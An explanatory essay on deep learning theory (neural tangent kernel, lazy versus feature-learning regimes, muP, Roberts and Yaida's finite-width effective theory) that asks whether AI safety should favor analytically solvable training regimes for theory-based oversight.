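# Should AI safety favor training regimes that stay analytically tractable over marginally more capable ones?

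## Width, depth, parameterization and what makes training solvable

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and training adjusts them until the outputs fit a set of examples. Developers choose how wide and deep to make a network, and how to shrink its starting weights and step sizes as it grows. These choices determine whether theorists can approximately solve its training on paper or have to run it to see what happens. In 2022 two physicists suggested that someone who cares about AI safety might prefer solvable training even if another kind performs better. Critics replied that networks trained this way are predictable because they learn less.

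### A small network and its settings

Most of the theory concerns the multilayer perceptron, or fully connected network, which is a component of virtually every network in practical use (Hanin, 2026, *Neural Networks*). A small example has two inputs, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Each neuron in the first hidden layer multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant called a bias, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The second hidden layer does the same with the four numbers from the first, and the output is a weighted sum of the four numbers from the second, plus a bias.

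The width n is the number of neurons in each hidden layer, here 4. The depth L is the number of hidden layers, here 2, though some definitions also include the output layer. The aspect ratio L/n is 0.5. This network has 28 weights and 9 biases. Theorists write θ for the list of all 37 parameters and f(x;θ) for the output on an input x.

Training starts from random parameters, drawn according to a rule called the initialization. Gradient descent then computes the loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the correct answers, and moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers it. The learning rate η sets the size of the move.

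The initial weights and learning rate must change as the network grows. A neuron that takes input from a layer of width n adds up n terms with random signs. If the typical weight size stays fixed, this sum grows like √n, so the weights need a typical size of 1/√n to keep it steady. A parameterization is the rule for how both the initial weights and the learning rate change with size. Two parameterizations that give nearly the same network at one width may give very different networks at a hundred times that width.

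### The linearized network and its kernel

The output depends on the parameters in a tangled way, because weights in one layer multiply results that depend on weights in the layer before. Close to the starting point θ₀, though, a straight-line approximation works:

f(x;θ) ≈ f(x;θ₀) + ∇f(x;θ₀)·(θ−θ₀)

Here ∇f(x;θ₀) lists, for each parameter, how fast the output on x changes when that parameter changes. The right-hand side is the linearized network, which is linear in the parameters but still nonlinear in the input, since these slopes depend nonlinearly on x. The slopes act as a fixed set of features, and training only changes how much weight each one gets.

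Suppose the loss is half the sum of squared errors over training inputs xᵢ with labels yᵢ. Gradient descent with small steps moves the parameters at the rate −η Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ)[f(xᵢ) − yᵢ]. Any movement of the parameters changes the output on an input x by ∇f(x) times that movement, so the output changes at the rate

df(x)/dt = −η Σᵢ K(x,xᵢ)[f(xᵢ) − yᵢ], with K(x,x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′)

The function K is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), introduced by Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) in *Neural Tangent Kernel*. It measures how much a training step on x′ changes the output on x, and it is large when the same parameters strongly affect the outputs on both inputs.

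So far this holds for any network. In general it does not help much, because the slopes shift as the parameters move and K shifts with them. In the linearized network the slopes keep their starting values, so K is constant. The training errors then obey a linear differential equation with constant coefficients. Writing e for the list of errors and K for the table of kernel values between training inputs, the solution is

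e(t) = exp(−ηKt) e(0)

If the table K is invertible, the errors decay to zero, and the output on a new input x settles at

f(x) = f₀(x) + K(x,X) K⁻¹ [Y − f₀(X)]

where f₀ is the output before training and X and Y are the training inputs and labels. This is kernel regression, a method with a long history outside neural networks. As Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, point out, nobody has to run gradient descent to get the answer: the kernel and the outputs at initialization are enough, for every moment of training as well as for the end.

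As an example of the formula, suppose two training examples have labels 1 and 0, the network initially outputs zero everywhere, and the kernel is 2 between each example and itself and 1 between the two. The average of the two errors then decays at the rate 3η and their difference at the rate η, so the network fits what the examples have in common three times as fast as what separates them. Jacot and colleagues proved that, in general, training converges fastest along the kernel's largest principal components. For a new input with kernel value 1.5 to both examples, the trained network adds half of each label and outputs 0.5.

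### Why width freezes the hidden layers under one scaling

A real network is only as predictable as its linearization is accurate, and that depends on how far its hidden layers have to move. Hanin gives a short argument for a network with one hidden layer,

f(x) = (1/(c√n)) Σᵢ aᵢ φ(zᵢ(x))

where zᵢ is the sum arriving at neuron i, φ is the nonlinear function, the output weights aᵢ start at a typical size of 1, and c is a divisor that the developer picks. At the start of training the output moves at a rate of about η/c², while each zᵢ moves at about η/(c√n). For the output to improve at the same pace at every width, η has to be about c². Each zᵢ then moves by about c/√n.

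Setting c = 1 gives the NTK parameterization, in which each hidden neuron moves by about 1/√n, or one part in a hundred at width 10,000. The output still changes by about 1, because each of the n neurons' movements contributes about 1/n in the same direction. Setting c = √n gives the mean-field scaling, in which every hidden neuron moves by about 1 regardless of the layer's width. The maximal-update parameterization (muP) extends this behavior to deep networks.

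When the NTK barely changes during training, theorists call the training lazy, or say it is in the kernel regime. In feature learning, the hidden representations, which are the numbers that the hidden layers compute for each input, change in response to the data. Training dominated by feature learning is called rich.

There is a continuum between the two. Karkada (2024), in *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes*, argues from a three-layer toy model that if the output is to learn at a width-independent pace and no layer is to sit idle, a developer has one free choice left: an exponent r between 0 and 1/2, which Karkada calls the richness. The movement of each hidden neuron scales as n^(r−1/2). The leading term that the linearization leaves out scales as n^(2r−1), relative to the term it keeps. At width 10,000, and ignoring constant factors, that gives:

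| Richness r | Movement per hidden neuron | Leading neglected term |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (NTK parameterization) | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 1/4 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 1/2 (muP) | 1 | 1 |

At infinite width, every setting below 1/2 leads to lazy training, and only muP avoids it. At finite width, the change is gradual. The default initialization in common software lies off this scale, and Karkada found that training with it diverged once the network was wide enough. Lee and colleagues nevertheless got lazy training from ordinary initial weights by shrinking the learning rate as width increased, so initialization alone does not determine which regime a network is in. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) makes the general point that initialization scale, learning rate and width determine it jointly.

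The lazy limit has strong mathematical support. Jacot and colleagues proved that as the hidden layers of a network of fixed depth grow infinitely wide, the NTK stops depending on the random initial weights and stays constant through training. Lee and colleagues tested how networks approach that limit by training ones with three hidden layers on 128 images of handwritten digits for 131,072 steps. As the width n increased, the relative change in the first and last weight matrices fell as 1/√n, the change in the middle ones fell as 1/n, and the change in the kernel fell at close to 1/n. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (2026) extends the theory to a broad class of loss functions, with an approximation error that shrinks as 1/√n up to logarithmic factors.

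These results depend on holding depth fixed because random fluctuations accumulate across layers. In a random network with n neurons per layer, each layer multiplies the size of the signal by a factor near 1 that fluctuates with a variance of order 1/n. Over L layers, the fluctuations accumulate to order L/n, which Hanin treats as the network's effective depth. A network with a thousand neurons per layer and a thousand layers is therefore far from the infinite-width limit.

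### The same network, lazy and rich

A model can enter the lazy regime without being wide. In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) showed that essentially any smooth model trains lazily if its output starts near zero and is multiplied by a large enough number. With a large multiplier, a tiny movement of the parameters produces the required change in the output, so training finishes before the slopes ∇f change much. Their criterion is that the loss should fall by a large fraction while the slopes change by only a small one.

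They illustrated this with a network of 20 neurons and 15 training points, which they made lazy by enlarging its initial weights. Simon, Kunin and colleagues reproduced the demonstration in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), using an explicit output multiplier α. A "student" network with one hidden layer of n = 200 neurons learns to imitate a "teacher" with three hidden neurons on two-dimensional inputs. The student's output is α/n times the sum over its hidden neurons.

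With α = 0.1, training is rich. The student's weights grow a lot and turn until they cluster around the three directions of the teacher's neurons. With α = 30, the weights hardly move, but the loss still drops. In the previous formula, α = 30 puts a factor of 0.15 in front of the sum, about twice the 1/√n of the NTK parameterization, while α = 0.1 gives a tenth of the mean-field factor 1/n.

The two runs use the same student size and task, so a developer can choose whether training is lazy at a given width. The teacher's three directions can be read off the rich student's weights, while the lazy student's weights keep roughly the random directions they started with. In a version with 100-dimensional inputs, 50 neurons and 1,000 training points, Chizat and colleagues found that test error rose as they enlarged the initial weights, until it leveled off at the error of the linearized model.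 A three-neuron teacher favors feature learning, though, because there are only three directions to find. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* predicts that rich training helps most when the starting kernel fits the task badly, which seems to be true here.

### Weak and strong coupling

The physicists' side of the debate speaks of coupling, and a pair of springs is enough to explain the word. Hang two equal weights on two equal springs and join the weights with a third spring. Let the coupling g be the stiffness of the joining spring divided by the stiffness of the others. At g = 0 each weight bobs independently and the solution is elementary. For g above zero, when the weights move in opposite directions, their frequency is √(1+2g) times the uncoupled one. Perturbation theory solves the easy case exactly and adds corrections in powers of the small number:

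√(1+2g) = 1 + g − g²/2 + g³/2 − 5g⁴/8 + …

Expanding √(1 + 2g) in powers of g gives 1 plus a series of corrections. At g = 0.01, the first two corrections bring the total to 1.00995, which is within a millionth of the exact value. This is weak coupling, where a few terms describe the system well. At g = 2, the successive corrections are 2, −2, 4 and −10, so the running total goes 3, 1, 5, −5, while the true answer is about 2.236. This is strong coupling, where adding terms makes the estimate worse and no finite number of them gives the right answer. Taking the square root directly still gives the exact answer at g = 2, so another method may solve a strongly coupled system even where the expansion is useless.

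Training is easy to analyze for infinitely wide neural networks in the NTK parameterization. Physicists call this case the free theory, because the neurons no longer influence one another's statistics. The coupling, which measures the strength of that influence, is L/n (depth divided by width) for a plain network in this parameterization, and a more general formula for the coupling γ covers other parameterizations. When L/n is small but not zero, a few correction terms capture some feature learning. In muP, the coupling does not shrink as the network widens, so adding width does not bring the network closer to the free theory.

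Nuclear TALENT's *ANNs in the large-width limit*, teaching material for nuclear physicists, tests different depth-to-width ratios on a real problem, predicting the binding energy of an atomic nucleus from its numbers of protons and neutrons. Networks with four layers, counting the output layer, and widths of 1,000, 120, 10 and 4 had ratios of 0.004, 0.033, 0.4 and 1. Their average errors were 3.6, 2.52, 56 and 72 MeV (million electronvolts). The error was lowest at 0.033, a small but nonzero ratio, as expected from the theory.

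The two bad results are weaker evidence than they look. A network of width 4 has very few parameters as well as a high ratio, and the 56 MeV is an average over runs that mostly ended near either 3 or 72 MeV. Strong coupling in a narrow network also differs from strong coupling in a wide muP network, where the chosen scaling makes the hidden layers move a lot and training stays stable.

### What theory-based oversight would mean

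Theory-based oversight means judging what a trained network will do from calculations about its training, with a stated error, in addition to testing it. An overseer would use the architecture, parameterization and training data to calculate the network's expected output for an input of concern, such as a request it should refuse. In the kernel regime, the formulas of Lee and colleagues also give the spread of outputs across random initializations. The overseer would then compare the calculation with the trained network's actual output. A gap larger than the stated error would mean either that the theory did not apply to this network or that the training had not gone as described.

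The calculation could also let the overseer predict how a change to the training data would affect the output, which testing can show only after retraining. In the example with two training points, the output on the new input was half the first label plus half the second. Changing the second label from 0 to 1 would therefore raise that output from 0.5 to 1. For a network in the kernel regime, the same arithmetic would trace any output back to the training examples behind it.

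Stating the size of the error is the harder part. A theorem that the error shrinks as 1/√n for wide enough networks does not give the error for one particular network. Chizat and colleagues give an explicit bound for squared loss, using quantities one can in principle measure near the starting point, but the bound grows with the square of the number of training steps.

Theorists also disagree about which regime to study. Simon and colleagues list safety among their reasons for wanting a theory of training, arguing that a technology is hard to regulate when nobody can describe it clearly. But they conclude that the lazy limit is probably the wrong one to study because it leaves out feature learning. Hanin likewise calls the limit's simplification "spectacular" but its loss of explanatory power "steep".

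## The case for keeping networks weakly coupled

In *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021), the physicists Dan Roberts and Sho Yaida show how to calculate what a network of finite width has learned by the end of training. The book grew out of research with Boris Hanin and uses the NTK parameterization throughout. In a 2022 online discussion of the book, a critic objected that muP keeps a network learning features at any width, so anyone who trains in the NTK parameterization is undermining their own work.

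Roberts replied that muP is strongly coupled, so many of the book's tools do not work there, including the formula for the trained network. Turning the phrase around, he suggested that perhaps "if your interest is safety, you'd be shooting yourself in the foot" by using muP. He ended the sentence with a smiley, but he and Yaida made the point seriously in a later reply. They wrote that even if muP turned out to be better for every task, its strong coupling would make it hard for theorists to analyze, and that might count against it on safety grounds.

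They also disputed the critic's premise. Every real network has finite width, and finite-width networks learn features in either parameterization. Even in the infinite limit, networks in the NTK parameterization still learn features if depth grows in proportion to width. This parameterization is also close to what practitioners commonly used, so a theory of it describes real practice. How much of this is right depends on the calculation in the book.

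### Why a physicist expects a short description

*Why is AI hard and Physics simple?* (Roberts, 2021) explains why such a calculation should be possible. If any group of a system's N parts can interact, there are about 2^N possible interactions. A theory that needs a separately measured strength for each one is useless, because measuring them all takes about as many experiments as the theory could ever predict. The laws of physics need far fewer measurements because only a few parts interact at a time, they interact with their neighbors, and the same rule holds everywhere. Once physicists have measured the charge of the electron, they can predict the result of almost any experiment with light and matter.

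Roberts looks for a similar simplicity in neural networks but does not expect to find it in the weights. The language model GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, which take up a file of about 700 gigabytes. Someone with that file can run the model on any input but cannot explain its answers.

The alternative is to describe how a network's outputs on different inputs vary together across random initializations. For 100 inputs, a fully general description needs about 2^100 numbers, or 10^30. At infinite width, the correlations between pairs are enough, which takes about 100² numbers, or 10,000. The first correction for finite width adds correlations among groups of four, which takes about 100⁴, or 100 million. The description therefore gets longer as the network gets narrower, even though the network has fewer weights. A hundred million numbers is already a lot for 100 inputs, and computing them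 is a separate problem.

### Infinite width as the non-interacting case

Roberts and Yaida begin with the Taylor series of the trained network around its initial parameters. Linearization keeps only the first two terms, which is not valid in general. The series has infinitely many terms, each term is random because the initial parameters are, and the final parameters depend on everything that happened in training. These difficulties disappear at infinite width, where the second and higher derivatives stop mattering, the remaining terms follow simple distributions, and the training equations become linear.

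This is the free theory, and a single hidden layer shows why its neurons do not interact. Once the layer before it has produced its numbers, the sum arriving at each neuron follows a bell curve over the random choice of weights. The variance of that curve is

G = C_b + (C_W/n) Σⱼ φ(zⱼ)²

Here C_b and C_W set the size of the initial biases and weights, zⱼ is the summed input to neuron j in the previous layer, and φ is the nonlinear function. Every neuron in the new layer has the same G.

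If n is infinite, the average over j is a fixed number and the neurons' values are independent of each other. If n is finite, G varies slightly between random initializations. An unusually large value at one neuron is then a sign that G is high, which makes large values at the other neurons more likely. This statistical dependence is the interaction, and its strength is proportional to 1/n.

Banta, Cai and colleagues (2023), a separate group of physicists, checked this part of the theory in *Structures of Neural Network Effective Theories* by rederiving the corrections with diagrams like those used in particle physics. Their rule for how correlations among four neurons pass from one layer to the next matched the book's, and they extended the analysis to groups of six and eight. They studied networks only at initialization, so their work confirms the theory's starting point but does not test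 its equations for training.

The fluctuations in G accumulate with depth, so the corrections come in powers of L/n rather than 1/n. By the last layer, the variance of G divided by the square of its average is about νL/n, where ν depends on the nonlinear function. Roberts and Yaida find that ν is 5 for ReLU and 2/3 for tanh, a smooth S-shaped function.

The result assumes that the developer has tuned the initial weights to criticality, so that signals neither grow nor shrink exponentially through the layers. This requires C_b = 0, with C_W = 2 for ReLU and C_W = 1 for tanh. Some activation functions, such as the sigmoid, have no critical setting.

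### How the kernel changes during training

At finite width the NTK moves during training, and the theory has to follow it. Roberts and Yaida do this with further quantities that they compute at initialization. The first is the differential of the NTK, or dNTK. If every parameter has the same learning rate, it is

dNTK(x₀; x₁, x₂) = Σᵢⱼ [∂²f(x₀)/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ] · [∂f(x₁)/∂θᵢ] · [∂f(x₂)/∂θⱼ]

The second derivatives measure how the slopes at x₀ change as the parameters move. The other two factors are the directions in which training on x₁ and x₂ pushes the parameters. The dNTK therefore measures how much the output at x₀ curves along those directions. To a first approximation, it also determines how much the NTK changes in one training step.

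The dNTK changes too, at a rate set by two second differentials, the ddNTKs. One contains third derivatives of the output, and the other contains products of two second derivatives. For a single training example with error e, one step of gradient descent changes the output on that example by

−ηK e + ½η² (dNTK) e² − ⅙η³ (first ddNTK) e³ + …

We can check this by hand with a two-weight network. Let the output be f = ab, with both weights starting at 1, a target of 2 and a learning rate of 0.1. The error is −1, the NTK is a² + b² = 2, and the dNTK is 2ab = 2. One step moves both weights to 1.1, so the output becomes 1.21. In the formula, the NTK term contributes 0.2 of the 0.21 increase and the dNTK term contributes 0.01. The first ddNTK is zero because all third derivatives of f are zero.

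The NTK rises from 2 to 2.42. The dNTK accounts for 0.4 of the increase and the second ddNTK for 0.02. A linearized network would have reached an output of 1.2 with its NTK still at 2. When the output reaches 2, both weights are √2 and the NTK has doubled to 4, so this tiny network is far from the kernel regime.

Roberts and Yaida show that in a wide network with the NTK parameterization, the effects of the dNTK and the ddNTKs are small, of order 1/n for width n. These effects grow with depth L, reaching order L/n relative to the NTK. The coefficients of L/n can also be small. For a tanh network with a single input, the ddNTKs are at most about a twelfth of L/n relative to the NTK.

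The ddNTKs also change during training, but only by amounts of order 1/n², so they are constant at this level of accuracy. This closes the system of equations. The constant ddNTKs determine how the dNTK changes, the two together determine how the NTK changes, and all of them determine how the output changes. In muP the differentials do not become small as width grows, so the chain of equations cannot safely be truncated at any point.

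When the NTK changes during training, the network is learning features, because the slopes that make up the NTK are the network's features. Roberts and Yaida illustrate this without a neural network by adding a small quadratic term to a linear model. The term makes the model's features depend on its parameters, so the features change as the model trains. They call this a minimal model of representation learning. Describing a real network also requires a cubic term, because the ddNTKs are of the same order as the effects of the dNTK.

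### A formula for the trained network

The equations are still nonlinear, but every nonlinear term is small because it contains a dNTK or a ddNTK. Roberts and Yaida therefore split the output into a free part and an interacting part. The free part is how the output would evolve if the NTK stayed at its initial value, and its training errors decay exponentially. Using those errors in place of the true ones in the small terms changes the result only at order 1/n². The remaining sum of decaying exponentials over the training steps is a geometric series, which can be computed exactly.

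Yaida, in *Effective Theory of Deep Neural Networks*, a set of lecture slides, writes out the result, which fills a page. With most of the indices left out, it has this form:

f(x) = f₀(x) − K(x,X) K⁻¹ e₀ + [dNTK terms] e₀² + [ddNTK terms] e₀³ + O(1/n²)

Here e₀ is the list of errors on the training examples before training begins. The first two terms are the kernel formula, evaluated with the NTK of the particular random network. The next two terms contain the dNTK, and the four after those contain the ddNTKs.

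Each correction compares a differential at the input x with the value that kernel regression would infer for it from the training inputs. If x is a training input, the two are equal and the correction is zero. So, according to the formula, feature learning changes the network's outputs only on inputs outside the training set, which are the ones an overseer would most want to know about.

The corrections also grow with the square and cube of the initial errors, so a network that starts further from the right answers changes its features more.

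The formula also depends on the training algorithm, through factors that the book calls algorithm projectors. Gradient descent and quite different methods lead to the same trained network at infinite width but to different ones at finite width, and the projectors contain the whole difference. Yaida considers this a strength of the theory, since the choice of algorithm affects real networks too.

The formula gives the trained network for a single random initialization. Roberts and Yaida also calculate the joint statistics of the initial output, the neural tangent kernel (NTK) and its differentials. With these statistics, the formula gives a distribution over all the networks that the same training recipe could produce. That distribution is close to a bell curve, and its departures from one can be computed.

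The solution requires squared-error loss and a learning rate low enough for the errors to decay. The nonlinear function also has to be smooth, which rules out ReLU because its kink breaks the expansion in the learning rate. The paper suggests smoothed relatives such as GELU. It concentrates on multilayer perceptrons, though the method is expected to extend to other architectures with a suitable infinite-width limit.

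Nearly all the evidence for the formula is derivation. The book prints no experimental checks, but says they were run and kept in "the privacy of our own computerized notebooks", on the grounds that any reader with modern software can repeat them. That may be fair for a textbook, but someone relying on the formula to judge a dangerous system would want to see the results.

### How large the neglected terms are

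Roberts and Yaida show that fourth and higher derivatives of the output contribute only at order 1/n² or smaller, so the output and its first three derivatives are enough at order 1/n. Depth multiplies each factor of 1/n by L. The formula keeps corrections of order L/n, so its error is of order (L/n)².

Taking the kernel prediction as 1 and ignoring constant factors gives these sizes:

| Example network | L/n | Correction kept | Largest term dropped |
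|---|---|---|---|
| 10 layers, width 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 10 layers, width 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

At L/n = 0.01, the formula leaves out about 0.01% of the prediction and about 1% of the effect of feature learning. At L/n = 0.1, it leaves out about 1% of the prediction and about 10% of the effect. In the 2022 discussion, the two physicists presented this as a practical advantage, because researchers can use the theory to estimate what it leaves out and often don't need to compute the next term.

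A small aspect ratio does not guarantee a small error, though. In an appendix, Roberts and Yaida identify the real expansion parameter as νL/n, where ν depends on the nonlinear function. For tanh at L/n = 0.1, this parameter is about 0.07 and its square is 0.004, which is better than the table suggests. For ReLU at the same ratio, it is 0.5 and its square is 0.25, so even the theory of the untrained network is shaky there.

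The constants also depend on the training data, since the corrections are sums over pairs and triples of training examples, weighted by their initial errors. (L/n)² therefore gives only the rate at which the error shrinks, as the 1/√n theorems do for the lazy limit. An overseer who needed a reliable estimate of the error would need someone to calculate the next order or measure the discrepancy directly. Roberts and Yaida describe computing the higher orders as systematic but tedious.

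### Feature learning against seed-to-seed fluctuation

Roberts argues that a good network needs a small but nonzero L/n. Zero would be best if the only aim were an accurate formula, because the kernel solution is then exact, but the network would learn no features. The dNTK and the ddNTKs grow with L/n, so a deeper network learns more features. The differences between random initializations (seeds) also grow with L/n.

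The relative variance of G in the last layer is about νL/n, so its typical relative fluctuation is about √(νL/n). At L/n = 0.01, G varies from seed to seed by about 22% in a ReLU network and 8% in a tanh network. At L/n = 0.1, it varies by about 71% in the ReLU network and 26% in the tanh network.

Tuning the weights to criticality no longer helps much when the fluctuations are large, because the average network may be well behaved while signals explode or vanish in most individual ones. Roberts and Yaida describe networks with a depth-to-width ratio, L/n, far above 1 as chaotic, with no useful effective theory. In the 2022 discussion they added that muP does not avoid the problem, because a network that is too deep for its width fluctuates in that parameterization too. On this view, keeping L/n small is partly what good training requires anyway.

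To estimate the best ratio, Roberts and Yaida turn to information theory. They split the neurons of the output layer into two equal halves and ask how much one half reveals about the other, a quantity called mutual information. With m output neurons and u = νL/n, it comes to

I ≈ (m²/32) u² − (m²(20 + 3m)/192) u³

The first term grows with depth because the neurons become more strongly associated. The second eventually pulls the total back down. The maximum lies at u = 4/(20 + 3m), which gives the optimal aspect ratio

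r* = 4 / [(20 + 3m) ν]

Some values:

| Output neurons m | r* for tanh | r* for ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.016 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.0003 |

For a network of width 1,000 with ten outputs, the best depth would be about 120 layers for tanh and 16 for ReLU. Every value in the table is well below 1, and the expansion parameter u at the optimum is always below 0.2. Roberts and Yaida take this as evidence that the best networks fall within the range where their theory works.

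The estimate describes only an untrained network responding to a single input. It uses mutual information as a proxy for performance after training, based on a known principle in unsupervised learning that good representations share a lot of information. The mutual information is also tiny, reaching a maximum of about a hundredth of a bit with ten outputs. Roberts and Yaida reply that a small number is expected before training.

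The estimate of the optimum may also be inaccurate, because it leaves out the third term of the series. At the maximum, the second term is always two-thirds the size of the first, whatever the network, so the third may well be substantial too, and including it could move the optimum quite a bit. The paper considers the estimate justified as long as u is small. Although u is small, the second term multiplies it by 20 + 3m, which cancels the benefit.

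The dependence on m is also hard to accept as design advice. With 1,000 outputs and a width of 1,000, the formula gives an optimal depth of two layers for tanh and about a quarter of a layer for ReLU. The formula is better evidence that an optimum exists than of where it lies. The networks trained on nuclear binding energies, which did best at a ratio of 0.033, also support only the existence of an optimum.

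### How residual connections raise the optimum

Many modern networks are deeper than this formula would allow, and they rely on residual connections. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so the layer only has to compute a change. Engineers introduced these connections because very deep networks without them had higher errors than shallower ones, even on the training data, although the extra layers could in principle have passed the signal through unchanged.

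Roberts and Yaida explain the puzzle by fluctuations. Without residual connections, a very deep network has gone past its optimal ratio into the chaotic range. The copied signal arrives in better condition and keeps the fluctuations down. Let ρ be the strength of the copy, where 0 means no residual connection. The initial weights then need a smaller variance to stay at criticality, by a factor of 1 − ρ², and the constant ν falls to

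- (2/3)(1 − ρ⁴) for tanh
- (1 − ρ²)(5 − ρ²) for ReLU

Because r* is proportional to 1/ν, it rises as ν falls. With ρ² = 0.9 and ten outputs, r* increases from 0.12 to 0.63 for tanh and from 0.016 to 0.20 for ReLU. At a width of 1,000, the recommended depth for ReLU rises from 16 layers to about 195.

If a developer raises ρ with depth to keep a residual network at its optimum, the expansion parameter νL/n stays at 4/(20 + 3m) however deep the network becomes. Perturbation theory can therefore still apply to a residual network at a ratio L/n where it would fail for a plain one. By the same criterion, however, residual connections harm networks shallower than the plain optimum.

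In practice, ρ is usually set to 1, where the calculation gives no usable initialization. Criticality would require initial weights of zero, and a network that starts with those weights cannot learn properly. Deep networks with ρ = 1 therefore need another way to control their signals, such as normalization steps that rescale them. For these more complicated architectures, Roberts and Yaida propose measuring signal sizes in small networks and adjusting the initialization accordingly. This approach combines theory with engineering and does not provide a formula for the trained model.

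### The weak claim and the strong claim

The more modest of the two arguments for weak coupling is that networks that perform well are already in the solvable regime. In the 2022 discussion, the two physicists said that many practical networks, from simple perceptrons to GPT-3, seem to perform well with aspect ratios around 0.01 and at most 0.1. If the leading corrections describe such networks accurately, a safety-minded developer gives up nothing by staying in the regime where the theory applies.

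This claim is about existing models, so measurements can refute it. A small L/n does not establish it, because L/n measures the coupling only in the NTK parameterization and similar ones. For example, a muP network with L/n = 0.01 is still strongly coupled.

The strong claim is that a developer who cares about safety should stay in the solvable regime even if another regime performs better. It matters only where the weak claim fails, since otherwise staying there sacrifices no performance. Roberts and Yaida made the strong claim tentatively, calling it an empirical question which parameterization performs better and not saying how much performance to give up for a safer network. The critic's main objection is that a network becomes more predictable only as it learns less. Roberts and Yaida granted that lowering L/n reduces feature learning and hurts performance wherever the task needs features.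 They answered with the weak claim, that the best ratio seems to be small anyway.

They also had a fallback argument for readers who accept neither claim. Even if nobody should train networks in the NTK parameterization, they wrote, the theory is a simple, solvable model of feature learning and might teach general principles that apply to safety. That would be a reason to study weakly coupled networks, but not a reason for developers to deploy them.

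The book doesn't provide enough support for the strong claim. It shows mathematically that weak coupling makes a trained network calculable to a known order. Whether that is worth a loss in performance depends on how large the loss is, whether the calculation would reveal anything that testing would miss, and whether muP will stay as hard to analyze as it was in 2022. Roberts and Yaida left the last question open, saying it would be very interesting to find tools for the strongly coupled regime.

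## Intermediate proposals that keep some feature learning

A developer who wants calculable training has options short of fully adopting the NTK parameterization. One is a parameterization partway between NTK and muP. Another is to pretrain a model by whatever method works best and keep the training close to linear only during fine-tuning, the shorter stage that adapts the model to particular uses.

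### A family of parameterizations with one free exponent

Yaida's *Meta-Principled Family of Hyperparameter Scaling Strategies* (2022) worked out the parameterizations that lie between the two. Roberts cited it in the 2022 comments on jylin04's summary of the book to show that muP is not the only parameterization in which very large networks learn features.

The derivation starts from a general rule with 2L + 1 exponents for a network of L layers, counting the output layer. Each layer has one exponent for how its initial weights shrink with width and another for how its learning rate shrinks, and the overall learning rate has its own exponent. All are zero in the NTK parameterization. Yaida then imposes three requirements, which leave almost no freedom in choosing the exponents.

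Signals in the hidden layers should stay about the same size at every width, which sets the initial-weight exponents of those layers to zero. The output layer can be an exception because no later layer uses its signal, an observation Yaida credits to the inventors of muP. The variance of the output weights can therefore shrink by an extra factor of 1/n^s, where s is free. In a wide network the outputs then start near zero, but training can still bring them to the right size.

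Each layer should also contribute equally to the NTK. Smaller output weights weaken the gradients that reach the hidden layers, which cuts those layers' contribution by a factor of n^s, so the output layer's learning rate has to fall by the same factor.

Finally, the outputs should change noticeably within a few steps at any width. The NTK is now n^s times smaller, so the overall learning rate has to be n^s times larger. One more exponent is redundant because multiplying the overall rate by some factor and dividing every layer's own rate by the same factor changes nothing.

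The only remaining parameter is s. The two changes to the output layer's learning rate cancel, so compared with the NTK parameterization, the output weights start n^(s/2) times smaller and the hidden layers' learning rate is n^s times higher. At width n = 10,000 with s = 0.5, the output weights start at a tenth of their NTK size and the hidden layers' learning rate is 100 times higher.

Setting s = 0 gives the NTK parameterization and s = 1 gives muP. The initial outputs would grow with width if s were below 0, and the changes in the kernel would grow with width if s were above 1. The parameter s is twice Karkada's richness r. After Yaida posted the paper, Greg Yang, one of muP's inventors, pointed out that the family already appeared in an appendix to the muP paper. Yaida's contribution is mainly the treatment of depth.

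### How s and depth together set the coupling

Yaida tracks how s affects the dNTK and the ddNTKs, the quantities that determine how much the NTK changes. The ddNTKs shrink by a factor of n^(2s) because of the changes in the output layer. They enter the training equations multiplied by the cube of the learning rate, which grows by n^(3s), so their effect is n^s times larger than in the NTK parameterization. There it was of order L/n, so in general it is of order

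γ = L/n^(1−s)

The average effect of the dNTK stays at L/n for every s. For any s above zero, the ddNTKs therefore dominate, and γ measures both how much the network's features change and how well the expansion works.

Yaida uses γ to sort the ways in which a network can become infinitely large:

| Limit | s | How the network grows | γ | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen kernel | 0 or more, below 1 | wider at fixed depth | 0 | exactly solvable, no feature learning |
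| Joint width and depth | 0 | depth in proportion to width | L/n | learns features, solvable if L/n is small |
| muP | 1 | wider at fixed depth | L | learns features, strongly coupled |
| "Missing limit" | between 0 and 1 | depth in proportion to n^(1−s) | any fixed value | learns features, solvable if γ is small |

The frozen-kernel row includes s = 0.9 as well as s = 0 because an intermediate parameterization preserves feature learning only if the developer also adds layers as the network widens. In muP, the coupling γ depends only on the number of layers, a whole number greater than 1, so it can't be reduced gradually. In the missing limit, γ can take any value, including one small enough for perturbation theory.

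The missing limit would also separate feature learning from seed-to-seed differences. At s = 0, both rise with L/n. At intermediate s, feature learning depends on γ, while the kernel's random fluctuations still depend on L/n. As the network grows at fixed γ, L/n goes to zero, so the fluctuations disappear and the feature learning remains. An overseer could then do one calculation for a training recipe and expect it to hold for nearly every seed, though this last step is an inference. Yaida says only that separating the two scales "might have practical consequences".

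### A network with 96 layers and a width of 12,288

These are the depth and width of GPT-3, although GPT-3 is a transformer, not a plain perceptron. The formula gives:

| s | n^(1−s) | γ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (NTK parameterization) | 12,288 | 0.008 |
| 0.25 | 1,167 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 111 | 0.87 |
| 1 (muP) | 1 | 96 |

The network has the same shape in every row, yet the coupling changes by a factor of 12,288. Changing the shape has far less effect. Doubling the depth only doubles γ, and the network would need about 1.2 million layers to reach a coupling of 96 at s = 0.

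A developer who wanted some feature learning and a usable expansion might aim for γ = 0.1, which for this network means s = 0.27. The kernel's fluctuations would still be of order 0.008, whereas a network that reached γ = 0.1 at s = 0 by adding depth would have fluctuations of order 0.1.

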